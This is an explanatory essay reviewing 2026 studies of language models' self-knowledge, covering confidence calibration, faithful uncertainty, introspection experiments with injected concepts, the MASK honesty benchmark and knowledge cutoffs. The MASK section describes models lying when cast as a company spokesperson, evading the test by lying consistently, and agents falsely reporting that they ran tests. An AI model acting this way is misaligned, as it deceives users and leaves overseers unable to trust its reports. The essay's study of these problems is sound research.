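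In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 29 small language models on 7,731 facts, such as the country where Balach Marri died. They turned each fact into a set of statements, one for each possible answer ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran"), and calculated the probability the model assigned to each. They took the most probable statement as the model's answer and its share of the total probability as the model's confidence.

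They repeated this with five wordings of every fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model favours Afghanistan, the correct answer, on three wordings, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 70%, and Iran on the other two, with 60% and 50%. A tester who uses only one wording will conclude that the model knows the fact or that it doesn't, depending on the wording. A tester who requires the correct answer on a majority of wordings will conclude that the model knows the fact, and one who requires it on all five will conclude that it doesn't.

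Most of the models were overconfident when judged by a single wording. For Gemma 3 12B, one of the largest, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. The gap fell to 5 points when Kissling and colleagues averaged the confidence over all five wordings, counting a wording as zero if it favoured a different answer. In the example, this gives Afghanistan (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/5, or 48%. Counting how many wordings agree would give 60%, but this method worked less well. For Gemma 3 12B, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.084 for the average, 0.117 for the count and 0.185 for a single wording.

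The improvement may come partly from how they handled disagreement. When the wordings produced different answers, they kept the answer with the lowest confidence. In the example, that answer is Iran, with an average confidence of (0.6 + 0.5)/5, or 22%. Such answers are probably often wrong, so their low confidence looks like good calibration, but few users would have chosen them.

The number of answer options also mattered. Accuracy fell as the options increased, so a model could appear to know a fact when it had five options but not when it had 60. Oddly, adding "certainly" to the statements made two versions of Gemma 3 less overconfident. A model can also look overconfident because it gives a correct answer that the answer key omits. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that incomplete or disputed reference answers substantially distorted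 calibration estimates on trivia questions.

### Confidence in its own answers

A model's measured confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options twice, once as the model's own previous reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They later repeated the test with GPT-5.2.

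The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| How they measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is an average for one of the three methods, not the largest effect for a single model. With that method, the difference was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B.

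The researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, so at least three of them were answers it would not have chosen. This rules out the explanation that a model has better reasons for its own answers. The effect was generally smaller on three other sets of questions, including maths problems that the models had answered themselves, where the average differences ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. A slight difference in wording might explain some of the gap, since one version of the question used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

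Presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's own improved the model's calibration, but the calibration was still not good. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

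This is compatible with the study of code patches by Khullar and colleagues, in which the layout of the conversation alone hardly affected how well a model separated right patches from wrong ones. The study used AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. If a model raised its confidence in every answer by the same amount, its average confidence would rise but its AUROC would not change.

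Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that most of the miscalibration came from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. That training raised the expected calibration error by 13 points on average, and the chat format added about 3 more. They advise presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a confidence figure. This is easy and seems sensible, but it does not show which of the two figures is the model's real confidence.

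Studies also disagree on whether stated confidence is useful. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found it informative in both of the model families it tested. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four other families were more confident in invented answers than in correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Such low values are strange because they mean the confidence scores are informative but inverted. Reversing the ranking would give AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72.

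### Matching words to internal confidence

Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Some researchers instead study whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this faithful uncertainty. A model that always gives the same wrong date with a stated confidence of 95% would be badly calibrated but faithful.

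To measure faithfulness, researchers need a number for the model's internal confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), from Yale University and Google, estimated it from repeated answers. They had a model answer a question, then answer it 20 more times, and used another model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each new answer agreed with each sentence of the original. Agreement scored 1, contradiction scored 0, and anything else scored 0.5. The average score for each sentence was their estimate of the model's internal confidence in it.

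For example, if 12 of the 20 answers agree with a sentence, four contradict it and four don't address it, the internal confidence is (12 + 4 × 0.5)/20, or 70%. The basic faithfulness score, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines it, is:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

If the model had expressed 95% confidence in the sentence, its score would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. When an answer uses phrases such as "I think" instead of numbers, another model rates how decisive the wording sounds.

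On a refined version of this score, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 averaged 0.61 over ten datasets and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues then trained four small models to do better. They rewarded the models for stating confidence figures close to the internal ones, and gave good answers more weight when the model also correctly predicted how close its figures were. Of the two largest models, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the extra weight, Qwen3 8B scored only 0.51.

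The comparison favours the small models, because the researchers trained them on the measure used to judge them. The large models had only a prompt saying that they were highly self-aware, and most or all of their reasoning was turned off. The small models' prompt made the stronger claim that they had "perfect privileged access" to their internal confidence, but whether they have such access is one of the things a tester would want to find out.

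Agreement between answers may also not measure internal confidence, because it depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, a model would give nearly the same answer every time, so its estimated confidence would approach 100% even though it knew no more than at a higher temperature.

Counting an answer as 0.5 when it doesn't address a sentence causes another problem. Suppose a model includes a true detail in its first answer but in only four of the next 20. The estimate is then (4 + 16 × 0.5)/20, or 60%, even though the model may be certain of the detail and just not mention it often. Qwen3-32B can also misjudge whether two answers agree.

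The score is still useful for warning someone that a model's answer might change if they asked again. But a model could learn to give that warning by recognising the kinds of question on which its answers vary. Kadavath and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their models' predictions of what the models knew.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess from outside

People know whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that philosophers call this kind of knowledge privileged access, because other people can only infer such states from behaviour or other outside evidence. A model that describes itself accurately may not have such access, since it could have inferred the description from its own output or from text about AI. The obvious test is whether an outsider with the same evidence can describe the model just as accurately.

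In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they themselves would respond to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to information about themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes two problems with that conclusion. The models needed special training before they showed much sign of introspection, and they differed greatly from one another, so the second model may have done worse for a reason unrelated to privileged access.

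That paper therefore used a stricter test that involved no training. It compared a model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities the model assigned to the text. To pass, the model's answers had to predict its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers would, and they did not.

A test of temperature gave a similar result. An earlier study had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like knowledge of an internal setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had other models judge the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the results indicated that the model's self-reports relied on surface cues available to anyone. For example, a strange sentence suggests a high temperature.

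Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, reports more favourable evidence in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He changed models' internal states and checked whether the models noticed, rather than asking about their normal states. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, as it responded to a prompt such as "Tell me about dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. Finally, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

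A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "dust" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

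The successes depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. In one failure, the model denied detecting any thought after he injected "ocean", then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". He warns that models embellish their successful reports with details nobody can verify, such as how the injected thought felt.

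Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models, and they disagree about what it means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but not in Qwen2.5 72B. It then altered the prompt instead of the activations, and the first two models often still reported an injected thought. Even when they were given prompt manipulation as a possible answer, they could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. On this reading, the models can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify whether it is in their activations or in the prompt.

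*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes a position between the two. It found the results very sensitive to the prompt, but its controls did not explain all of them, so it concludes that models introspect to some extent. It argues that models can detect an injection without knowing its content, which they then guess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise describes evidence that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes.

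Lindsey's data fit this account fairly well. When he injected strong random patterns with no known meaning, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible connection to one another. In other trials it named the right word, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the pattern for "dust" also makes the model more likely to write "dust". It is harder to explain in this way how the model noticed the injection, since the idea of dust doesn't suggest that someone has tampered with the model.

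*Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that two open models could detect earlier injections. Giving the models a document about introspection as background cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped Qwen 32B. A tester who tried only one prompt could therefore have greatly underestimated either model.

The experiments show that some of a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state, so not everything it says about itself comes from text about AI. But they give little reason to trust a model's account of how it reached an answer. Even Claude Opus 4.1 missed or misnamed most injections in a test designed to reveal them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports alone often cannot show whether a model is introspecting, and that researchers need to find the internal process that produces the reports.

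### What a model believes

A model lies only if it says something it believes to be false. The MASK benchmark is meant to separate lies from ignorance by asking about the same fact under different conditions. One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for example by telling it to act as a company's spokesperson and answer a question about an embarrassing product recall. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally. If the model denies the recall as a spokesperson but confirms it when asked neutrally, the benchmark counts the denial as a lie. If it denies the recall both times, it may be mistaken.

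This is a better test of honesty than checking answers against the facts, but it treats the neutral answer as the model's belief. The five wordings Kissling and colleagues used show why that is risky. Asking the neutral question in several ways helps, because a model whose answers conflict has no settled belief to contradict. But this excludes the cases where the model is unsure, which are often the ones people have in mind when they complain that AI overstates its knowledge.

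The answer a model gives under pressure is also open to interpretation. A model that denies the recall may be playing the part the user assigned it, or claims in the prompt may have changed its answer. And if a model has a reason to lie in every setting, it will give the same false answer each time and appear honest.

The method is hardest to apply to an agent's reports on its own work. A tester can ask about a product recall in a fresh conversation because the model learned about it in training, but a fresh conversation has no record of whether the agent ran its tests an hour ago. The tester could ask again in the original session, but the false report is now part of the text the model is continuing, and the model may repeat it for that reason.

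### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or no information. Whether a model knows its own cutoff should be one of the easier things to check, because a tester can ask the model for its cutoff date and then ask about events from each month, such as election results, sports scores and software releases.

However, the measured cutoff is rarely a single date. People go on writing about an event for years, so a model's training data contain much less about the last few months than about earlier ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about events up to March, 45% of those about April to June, and almost none about later months. Its cutoff is March if it must answer most questions, and June if it only has to answer some reliably. If the model gives its cutoff as the previous October, it understates its knowledge by either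 standard.

A new model may repeat an older model's date because, when developers collect its training text, many people have written about older models and hardly anyone has written about the new one. Developers can correct this by including the right date in the model's training or instructions. Its answer will then be accurate, but it will have learned the date in the same way as any other fact. Lindsey makes this point about models that correctly describe themselves as transformers, the usual design for language models. They were trained to say so and need not have examined anything inside themselves.

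It is therefore safer to judge what a model's training covers by what it can do. GPT-5.2 showed that it knew about a later version of Django while fixing a bug, without being asked about its cutoff.

### The comparison with people

People are not reliable judges of themselves either. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and people show the same hard-easy effect as language models. It would be unfair to treat a model's errors about itself as a defect specific to AI without giving people the same tests.

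*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' self-monitoring, mentions calls for more formal comparisons of this kind. Psychologists already have a suitable measure, the M-ratio, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It measures how well someone's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well they perform the task. This would help test claims such as the supposed Dunning-Kruger effect in AI, where weak models looked less self-aware mainly because they got more answers wrong.

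A model's knowledge of itself is hard to measure for reasons similar to a person's, but researchers can run experiments on models that they can't run on people. A person who hears the same question 20 times remembers the earlier answers and may try to be consistent, whereas a model can answer each time without seeing its earlier answers. Researchers can also give two copies of a model the same conversation and change only who appears to have written the answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did.

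In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he repeated the test but also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text of the conversation. The experiment also shows that researchers can make a model claim an intention it never had, and that the claim can be sincere as far as anyone can tell.

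This kind of test requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers have that access for open models, but usually not for the commercial models these claims are most often about. Lindsey could run his experiments on Claude because he works for the company that makes it.
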